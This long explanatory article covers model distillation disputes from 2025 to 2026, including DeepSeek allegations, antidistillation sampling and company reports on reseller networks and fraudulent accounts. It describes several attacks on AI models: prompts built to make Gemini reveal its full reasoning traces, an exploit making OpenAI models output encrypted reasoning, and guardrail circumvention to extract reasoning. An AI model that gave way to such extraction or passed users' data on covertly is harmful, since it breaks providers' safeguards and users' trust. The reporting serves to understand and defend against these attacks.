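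In April, the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) presented the company as a serious threat to national security, with copying as one of the charges. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, and leading American companies told the committee they had "high confidence" of this, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025).

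According to CyberScoop, industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. In a letter, an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek staff getting around the models' guardrails to extract their reasoning. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had used its models to grade answers, according to Claims Journal (2025). The committee called the distillation "unlawful", although the law on this was unsettled and still is.

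DeepSeek gave its fullest public answer during *Nature*'s peer review. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. In the paper, they wrote that they had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. They added that they had not deliberately included OpenAI's text in the "cooldown", the last phase of the base model's training.

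DeepSeek's denial is fairly specific about reasoning examples but less so about other material. DeepSeek reused data from an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, for R1's non-reasoning skills, and a promise about the base model's web pages doesn't cover that data. The company said it graded mathematics and code with automatic checks and used its own V3 model to compare answers for helpfulness. This account conflicts with OpenAI's allegation if the allegation concerns R1, though DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models as graders in other work.

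Outside researchers mostly found DeepSeek's account of the reasoning training believable. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek had also applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that could not have learned to reason from copies of o1's answers on the web because it was released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

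DeepSeek staff probably collected answers from OpenAI's models, since Microsoft and OpenAI both reported it. DeepSeek also acknowledged that text generated by OpenAI's models had reached its base model through web data. But the public evidence did not show that R1's reasoning ability came from o1. That accusation rested on OpenAI's account of its own investigation, and reinforcement learning was another possible explanation that others could test.

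### Why reasoning traces became the prize

DeepSeek also let everyone read R1's reasoning, which made it easy to see how valuable reasoning traces were. R1 solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens.

Such a trace gives the student each calculation to train on, including the wrong turns and the points where the teacher backtracks. The final answer alone doesn't identify the method, since many methods, some of them bad, can lead to the same number. In the text-based objective described earlier, every token of the trace also adds a term to the sum, so one hard problem can supply thousands of training targets.

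DeepSeek measured the effect by fine-tuning smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples produced with R1. It gave these students no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, it took Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

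| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 800,000 R1 samples | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, "Zero" | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 800,000 R1 samples | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 800,000 R1 samples | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | No long reasoning | 9.3 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on the AIME. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than that much larger counterpart. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, but neither improved much, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer.

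The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher. That model has 671 billion parameters and needed expensive reinforcement learning before there were any traces to copy. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical but that going further may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The gains from distillation can also be narrow. The 1.5-billion-parameter model easily beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but scored 16 points lower at programming.

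A developer might need far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. They chose the questions for difficulty, variety and quality. They also controlled how long the model reasoned, using a technique they called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning too early, their software added "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work and correct a mistake. When it went on too long, the software cut the reasoning short and made it answer.

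s1 scored 50% on the 2024 AIME without extra thinking time and 57% with it. On competition mathematics, it beat o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released four months earlier, by up to 27%. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. DeepSeek's distilled model scored about 16 points higher than s1 and was trained on 800 times as many samples, though the two projects used different teachers and slightly different students.

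*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result to mean that a pretrained model already has a latent ability to reason, which a few good examples bring out. This fits the Berkeley researchers' argument from 2023, and by 2025 anyone could download a much stronger student model than the ones they had used. On this reading, most of s1's ability came from Alibaba's pretraining, and the traces supplied less of it than s1's scores might suggest.

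The experiment was still bad news for companies trying to prevent copying, because limits on how much a customer can buy do little against someone who needs only a thousand answers. The "dozens" of accounts in the committee's report would have been more than enough for a project of that size. R1 also let developers get good traces without using an American API. The s1 team soon did so, replacing the Gemini traces with ones from R1 in a later version called s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

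### Summaries in place of traces

OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from the beginning, but Nolan pointed out that o1's visible answers still set out their steps, which might be enough to help train a rival. During 2025 and early 2026, developers increasingly showed summaries instead of raw reasoning. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, wrote that developers did this because they wanted to stop competitors from training on the reasoning.

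A summary of a few hundred tokens can show a customer which approach the model took, but it usually leaves out the failed attempts and exact calculations, which are much of what a student model would learn from. Honest customers lost these details too. If a model misread a date early in a long contract analysis, the full trace would contain the misreading, but a summary might report only that the model "checked the deadlines". Distillers could still train on the final answers. Providers went much further than summaries in the second half of 2026, with changes to the API.

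### An attempt to spoil the traces instead

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (April 2025), Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere noted that the fear of distillation gives companies a reason to summarize reasoning or restrict access. To let providers keep showing full traces, they proposed changing the traces slightly so that people could still read them but a student model trained on them would perform worse.

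The method works on one token at a time. When a student with parameters $\theta$ trains on a token $v$, its parameters move in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the student's error on some task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. For a small step, the change in that error is proportional to

$$\Delta(v) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

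A positive $\Delta(v)$ means that training on $v$ would make the student worse at the task. The provider doesn't know who will copy the trace or with what model, so it uses a small stand-in student called a proxy. It then chooses the next token from an altered distribution,

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)},$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's normal probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The weights become about 0.36 and 0.49, so the second word is now the likelier choice. If both words make sense in context, a reader may not notice.

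Calculating $\Delta$ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead copied the proxy and shifted the copy's parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases $\ell$. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a token, divided by $\varepsilon$, approximates that token's $\Delta$. The provider therefore has to run both small models alongside the large one to generate each token.

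How much accuracy the teacher loses depends on $\lambda$. At zero, the teacher writes as usual and the trace has no protection. Higher values spoil the trace more, but they also push the teacher toward less likely words and eventually toward mistakes. Savani and colleagues reported that they could make traces significantly less useful for distillation while preserving the teacher's performance. This would have a practical advantage over inserting errors, since a distiller who filters out wrong answers would keep a spoiled trace with a correct answer.

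Later researchers objected that a correct final answer is weak evidence of a good trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produced traces that were ungrammatical, contained nonsense tokens or repeated words in loops. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), one trace responding to an English question switches to another language. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking", because the teacher keeps its test score while its reasoning becomes less readable. These faults defeat much of the proposal's purpose, since traces are shown so that customers can follow them. They would also help a distiller find and discard the spoiled traces.

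The protection may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested student models that were trained on spoiled traces and then with reinforcement learning, and concluded that such defenses easily break. A serious competitor would probably use reinforcement learning anyway, as DeepSeek had with R1.

### Identity checks for OpenAI's best models

In April 2025 OpenAI also introduced Verified Organization, an identity check that business customers had to pass to use some advanced models and features through the API. An applicant needed a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offered the API, and could not use the same ID for several organizations at once, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

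This check makes it harder to run many accounts. A person with one passport and fifty email addresses could previously open fifty accounts, but would now need other people to lend or sell their documents. The check is weaker against an account that a verified person opens and then shares with a developer in Hangzhou. It also does nothing about traces that leaked before it was introduced or that come from other companies' models.

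Some paying customers had trouble with verification. In *"Organization could not be verified"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who wanted to use o3, the successor to o1, described trying a passport, a driver's license and a national identity card without success. The customer, who was paying $200, said the links kept expiring and support had not replied. Another user warned against emailing identity documents to OpenAI, because a separate company, Persona, handled the checks.

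By November 2026, OpenAI had added a separate check on businesses, which can require a tax number and official company documents. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that an individual may verify only one account or organization, and that staff cannot manually override a result. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts access to new or sensitive products but leaves older models open to people OpenAI has not identified.

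### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China and other unsupported regions. Chinese companies were getting around this through subsidiaries abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025). Anthropic gave two main reasons for closing the loophole: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and a subsidiary could use Claude to improve its parent's models through distillation.

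The new rule excluded any organization whose ownership put it under the control of a place where Anthropic did not sell its products. This included organizations "more than 50%" owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, though other ownership arrangements may also have counted as control.

Consider a software company in Singapore, where Anthropic does sell Claude. All of its staff and computers are in Singapore, and it builds an app for restaurants. Whether it can use Claude depends on who owns it:

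| Owners of the Singapore company | Share owned by Chinese companies | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company owns all of it | 100% | Yes |
| Two Chinese companies own 30% each, local investors the rest | 60% | Yes, if the stakes are added together |
| A Shanghai company and a Singapore company own half each | 50% | No |
| A Shanghai company owns 60% of a London company, which owns 80% of it | 48%, if the stakes are multiplied | Unclear |
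| A Chinese company owns 30%, the founders 70% | 30% | No |

In the London case, the Shanghai company holds a majority at each step and can probably appoint the people who run the Singapore business, even though its share of the profits is only 48%. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how to count indirect stakes. Anthropic could still exclude this business under the broader wording about control, and perhaps the half-owned one too if the Shanghai partner had the deciding vote. The percentage test also mentions only companies as owners, so a Chinese founder who lived in Singapore and personally owned the whole business would not obviously fail it.

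The American government uses similar ownership tests in sanctions and export controls, but Just Security described those as covering businesses at least half owned by parties the government has listed. Anthropic's rule had a slightly higher ownership threshold but applied to all owners from a country, whether or not anyone had accused them of wrongdoing.

The change mainly affected the overseas operations of majority-Chinese-owned companies, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported. Access depended on ownership, not use, so a restaurant app and an AI laboratory with the same parent both lost it. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and called it the first public move by a major American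 AI company to block customers by ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) made the broader claim that no American AI company had limited sales to China before, but OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China the previous year.

Anthropic still had to find out who owned a customer. The rule was easiest to apply to well-known businesses that signed contracts in their own names, because large companies' ownership is often listed in public registers or annual reports. A developer that wanted to hide could buy access through someone else instead of through its subsidiary.

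### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before R1 came out, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, the weights of certain AI models. It covered models only when someone moved the files. The rule took effect on January 13 but gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it.

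The control applied to closed models, those whose weights were unpublished, if they were trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations. Officials would normally refuse permission to send such weights abroad, reasoning that a theft could not be undone because anyone who obtained the file could copy it endlessly. An exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, store the weights in most of the world if they met security requirements. The control could also cover weights that a foreign developer had produced with chips made using American technology.

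Open-weight models were exempt because the bureau thought their benefits to researchers and small businesses currently outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model no more capable than the best open one, since a rival who could download an equally good model would have no reason to steal the closed one. Each strong open-weight release could therefore free some closed models from control.

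The threshold would have missed a model like R1 by a wide margin. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, excluding reasoning training. R1 was exempt as an open-weight model, but the figure suggests compute was becoming a poor guide to how well a model could reason.

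The rule did not cover API access. The bureau wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on apps and APIs, which it presented as the way for people around the world to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. This makes sense as a guard against theft of the weights, but it doesn't stop a customer from training another model on the answers. The bureau reasoned that countries of concern could not train advanced models of their own without thousands of advanced chips. Distillation doesn't remove that need, but it can help a country do more with the chips it already has.

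On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that the bureau would not enforce it in the meantime. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). They objected to the burden of the licensing system, especially on countries that wanted to buy American chips, and their objections had little to do with copying through APIs. Four months later, Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned subsidiaries under its own policy, which neither the abandoned rule nor the earlier chip controls had required.

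## February to September 2026: companies publish evidence of large-scale copying

In 2025, the public knew about DeepSeek's alleged copying mainly from remarks to newspapers and from a congressional committee's summary of what companies had told it. During 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published their own accounts of campaigns against their models. Anthropic gave the most numbers, counting exchanges, each of which is one request and the model's answer. Its largest count for a single company was 13 million exchanges in February and 151 million in September.

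The companies published much less about how they knew who had sent the requests. They also gave no measurement of how much the copying had improved anyone's model.

### Three accounts in February

On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which had investigated DeepSeek the year before. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said OpenAI had found "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had made similar accusations about R1, but now said DeepSeek was collecting answers to train R1's successor.

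A Reuters story carried by The News quoted more specific passages from the memo. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from. It said employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI made the memo public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

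On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the prompts were written to make it output the whole trace. The questions covered a wide range of tasks, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

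Google did not name a company or country behind this campaign. It said attempts to copy its models came from researchers and private companies around the world. But in written testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited Google's report as an accusation against Chinese companies. Lawfare also wrote in June that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all blamed Chinese companies in February, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in these disclosures.

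On February 23, Anthropic published the first detailed breakdown, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, accounted for over 13 million, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total. Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began or ended, so these counts do not give daily rates.

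All three companies wanted Claude's agentic abilities, meaning its skill at carrying out long tasks in steps with software tools, or its reasoning about such tasks. Moonshot and MiniMax also collected its programming work. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

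Anthropic alleged in its post that the three had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported a broader accusation, that they had violated corporate law.

Some people doubted that the numbers were large enough to mean much. An anonymous blog post, *Anthropic Alleges State-Sponsored AI Distillation by Chinese Labs, Drawing Industry Scrutiny*, collected their objections. One was that a single run of SWE-bench, a common test in which models fix software bugs, could produce more than 100,000 exchanges. That is plausible, because a model may take 200 steps per bug, and 500 bugs would then produce 100,000 exchanges. Another objection was that MiniMax had sold a product that used Anthropic's models, which would have produced a lot of traffic without any distillation.

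Benchmarking could explain the size of DeepSeek's total, but not the requests for Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. Such reconstructions are useful for training but not for measuring a score. The objection about MiniMax is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic did not say how it separated the product's traffic, if there was any, from the rest.

### Alibaba and the September counts

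Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters story on Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The exchanges targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, and Anthropic also wrote to White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

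On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which is known for image recognition. Because the periods range from two weeks to three months, the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
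|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not explain how it chose the shorter periods. If it picked the busiest ones, the averages for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi overstate their usual traffic.

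The September figure for Alibaba is more than five times the one in the June letter, but the two periods overlap by 36 days, from May 1 to June 5. At the letter's average rate, those days would account for about 23 million exchanges. That leaves 128 million for the 56 days from June 6 to July 31:

$$\frac{151 - 23}{56} \approx 2.3 \text{ million exchanges a day.}$$

The two figures are compatible because Anthropic reported that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The traffic may have more than tripled after the period covered by the letter, with a total of about 157 million exchanges from April 22 to the end of July. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later recognized more of the May traffic as Alibaba's, in which case the increase was smaller. Anthropic did not say which explanation was right.

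The account numbers are also hard to match. The June letter mentioned almost 25,000 accounts, but in September Anthropic described two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts and another whose size it didn't give. On the busiest days, more than 3,500 accounts were active, averaging about 850 exchanges each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A business running a programming agent all day could easily produce that much traffic, so the volume from any one account would not have revealed the campaign.

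### Resellers and secondhand transcripts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through reseller networks, which Chinese users call transfer stations. A network opens thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and disposable email addresses. It may also use stolen API keys to send requests through legitimate companies' accounts. It spreads its customers' requests across all these accounts and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude.

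One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Alibaba's first pool sent its traffic through home internet connections to hide its origin. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to the second.

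A developer can also get Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Resellers and other intermediaries see every conversation that passes through them, and some save and sell these conversations. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training data included transcripts from such vendors. Ordinary users of other companies' apps and routing services had written the prompts, and they generally did not know that anyone was keeping copies. Account bans do little against a company that buys data this way, because it doesn't need an account.

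According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect conversations for training. That may be right, but selling access to American models in China can also be a business in itself, and leaving out MiniMax's models would have helped hide who owned the service. Anthropic didn't say it had seen the service's transcripts in MiniMax's training data.

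Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, saved a large number of users' conversations and programming sessions with its MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce training data. Real sessions are valuable for this because they contain customers' actual problems, which a developer would struggle to invent. Xiaomi had offered a free trial of one of its models and then extended it, and most of the requests to Claude began as the extended trial was ending. Anthropic raised the possibility that Xiaomi had planned the trial to attract foreign developers whose work it could use.

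### Customers who were using Claude without knowing it

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude to answer some of their customers. It said Moonshot passed questions sent to Kimi on to Claude through a reseller's account, then returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and processed them to recover Claude's reasoning for training.

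In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way, most of them to Opus, Anthropic's line of large models. That is about 30,000 a day, or roughly an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic in the September table. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek was more selective, according to Anthropic. It checked which customers were using outside programming software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Opus.

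The customers had chosen a Chinese model, sometimes for very sensitive work, and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their requests. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded records from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person's movements were abnormal. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several businesses. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defense ministry, and these included working credentials for a government database.

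Most of the published examples involve Chinese or Russian institutions, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi together sent Claude the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of the requests had come through model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic said it had no indication that Xiaomi had sent Americans' data. It thought that sending users' data to Claude probably violated privacy laws and the companies' own terms.

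The people in the surveillance records and the employees whose data was in company files had even less say than the customers. Each request could also pass through a reseller, which might keep a copy. Anthropic's investigators examined some of this material closely enough to describe it publicly. If a Chinese business chose DeepSeek to keep its documents out of American hands, Anthropic may still have studied them. The company said it had shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate.

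The Chinese business outlet Caixin headlined its story on the report with Anthropic's claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data to Anthropic's model for distillation (*Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). This charge could hurt the companies more in China than an accusation of copying an American competitor, because it concerns their own customers.

### OpenAI's account of a campaign in July

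On September 30, OpenAI described a much smaller campaign aimed specifically at its models' reasoning traces, which it encrypts. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* said the operators had exploited a weakness in how the models handled encrypted reasoning from earlier conversations to make them reproduce it in readable form. It said the operators had not broken the encryption or gained access to stored conversations.

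OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the pattern, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation. It later fixed the flaw, which it said was also present in other companies' models.

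These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, but the s1 team had needed only 1,000 reasoning traces. If most of the 16,000 prompts worked, the operators would have collected many times that number in two days. However, OpenAI counted the prompts that fit the pattern and didn't publish how many produced a complete and accurate trace.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and it wasn't clear whether all of the activity was related. The remaining users might have been part of the same operation, customers of the same reseller, or unconnected people who had found the same weakness. The last possibility is realistic, since outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

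### What the evidence can establish

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions. In February, it listed the kinds of evidence behind them, including IP addresses, metadata, other signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same operators. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans.

An IP address is the numerical address from which a request arrives. If the request comes through a reseller, the address belongs to the reseller or to a home connection the reseller is using. Addresses are more informative when someone makes a mistake, such as logging in once from the office, or when hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts share them. Even then, they may identify only the network and not its customer. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic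 had to divide the traffic among the three companies, but it did not explain how.

Anthropic said it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Metadata is the information sent with a request apart from its text, such as an account name or the software that sent it. If the matches were sound, they are good evidence that people at the two companies used Claude despite the ban. They are weaker evidence of what those people did with the answers, because an AI researcher might also use Claude to write code or to see how a rival model performs.

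Timing is even weaker evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, but many honest customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out. Developers also test competitors' models heavily before launching their own, so traffic that matched MiniMax's product plans could be either copying or ordinary testing. Timing can support an attribution based on other evidence, but it could not identify MiniMax by itself.

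According to the September report, SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to launch and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used Claude to filter training data and clean up the reasoning it had collected. Engineers who ask a model for help with such work have to tell it what they are doing, so these requests may be the best evidence of what the data was for. Anthropic summarized the requests but did not publish them.

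Outsiders therefore can't check most of the attributions. In the September report, Anthropic's account of a fraudulent network of dating apps includes web domains and a server address that other investigators can look up, but the distillation chapter has no comparable list. CyberScoop found that OpenAI's post cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot, and OpenAI told the publication it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That reason has some merit, because a published list of telltale signs would help resellers avoid them. An independent auditor could examine the logs privately, but neither of Anthropic's reports mentions one.

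The companies' accounts partly corroborate one another. Just Security pointed out that OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's report, both from February, describe similar behavior by DeepSeek on two different platforms. In September, both companies also accused Moonshot of using similar methods to extract protected reasoning at around the same time. The accounts are not fully independent, since the companies exchange information about these campaigns and OpenAI published its account 20 days after Anthropic's. The accounts make it more likely that the campaigns happened, but they don't confirm any particular count.

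On September 8, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies, five of them also among Anthropic's seven, of distilling American models on a huge scale and extracting billions of tokens. The advisory might have provided a separate check, but parts of it are hard to reconcile with other information. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 and after the stated period had ended. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the other late entries.

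The agencies also said that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reported that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class, and its case studies mention Fable only in connection with Zhipu, which gave up on it and switched to weaker models. According to the same report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus. The agencies may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, but they did not say so, which leaves their advisory as better support for the general charge than for the details.

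### How the accused replied

The accused companies said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper published its story. None of the accused seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of Anthropic's September report. Their silence doesn't show that the charge is true, because a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to avoid discussing its training data either way, and an innocent company would still find it hard to disprove a claim based on someone else's private logs.

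Others answered for the accused companies. Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's AI industry research institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that developers everywhere use distillation. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

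China's Commerce Ministry replied to the American government, not to the companies. Its first statement followed American accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. The ministry denied the copying and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. On September 9, the ministry called the agencies' advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the two governments were about to hold talks.

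The ministry has a point about double standards, since American companies also distill one another's models. But even if distillation is normal, that doesn't rebut the charges about false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' data.

### What the accusers stood to gain

Anthropic had long supported export controls on chips, and in its February report it used the campaigns to defend them. It argued that much of China's progress came from American models, and that people were wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls had failed. It also said that large-scale copying requires advanced chips. Training the student model does, but the provider's own chips generate the teacher's answers.

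Money was also at stake. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* noted that distillation could threaten American companies' business because many Chinese models are free to use. Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's possible public offering of shares and to the question of whether Anthropic could defend its lead. An accusation of copying is a flattering way to explain to investors why cheap rivals are so good, but it also implies that rivals can copy the product.

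These interests are a reason to want better evidence, but they don't make the accusations false. Some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing to it, including that Alibaba's traffic apparently grew after Anthropic complained to the Senate.

### What an exchange count leaves out

An exchange can be a long solution to a programming problem or a one-word grade. In agentic work, a single task may take dozens of exchanges. If tasks averaged 50 exchanges each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would represent about 3 million tasks.

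A company's total can include exchanges with different purposes. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and counted 770,609 in the pipeline that processed Claude's reasoning traces. It said that most of the 3 million served to clean up material already collected. The totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek may likewise include forwarded customer requests that neither company used for training. One company also sent more than 12,000 requests to find a way to extract Claude's reasoning, but Claude rejected the vast majority.

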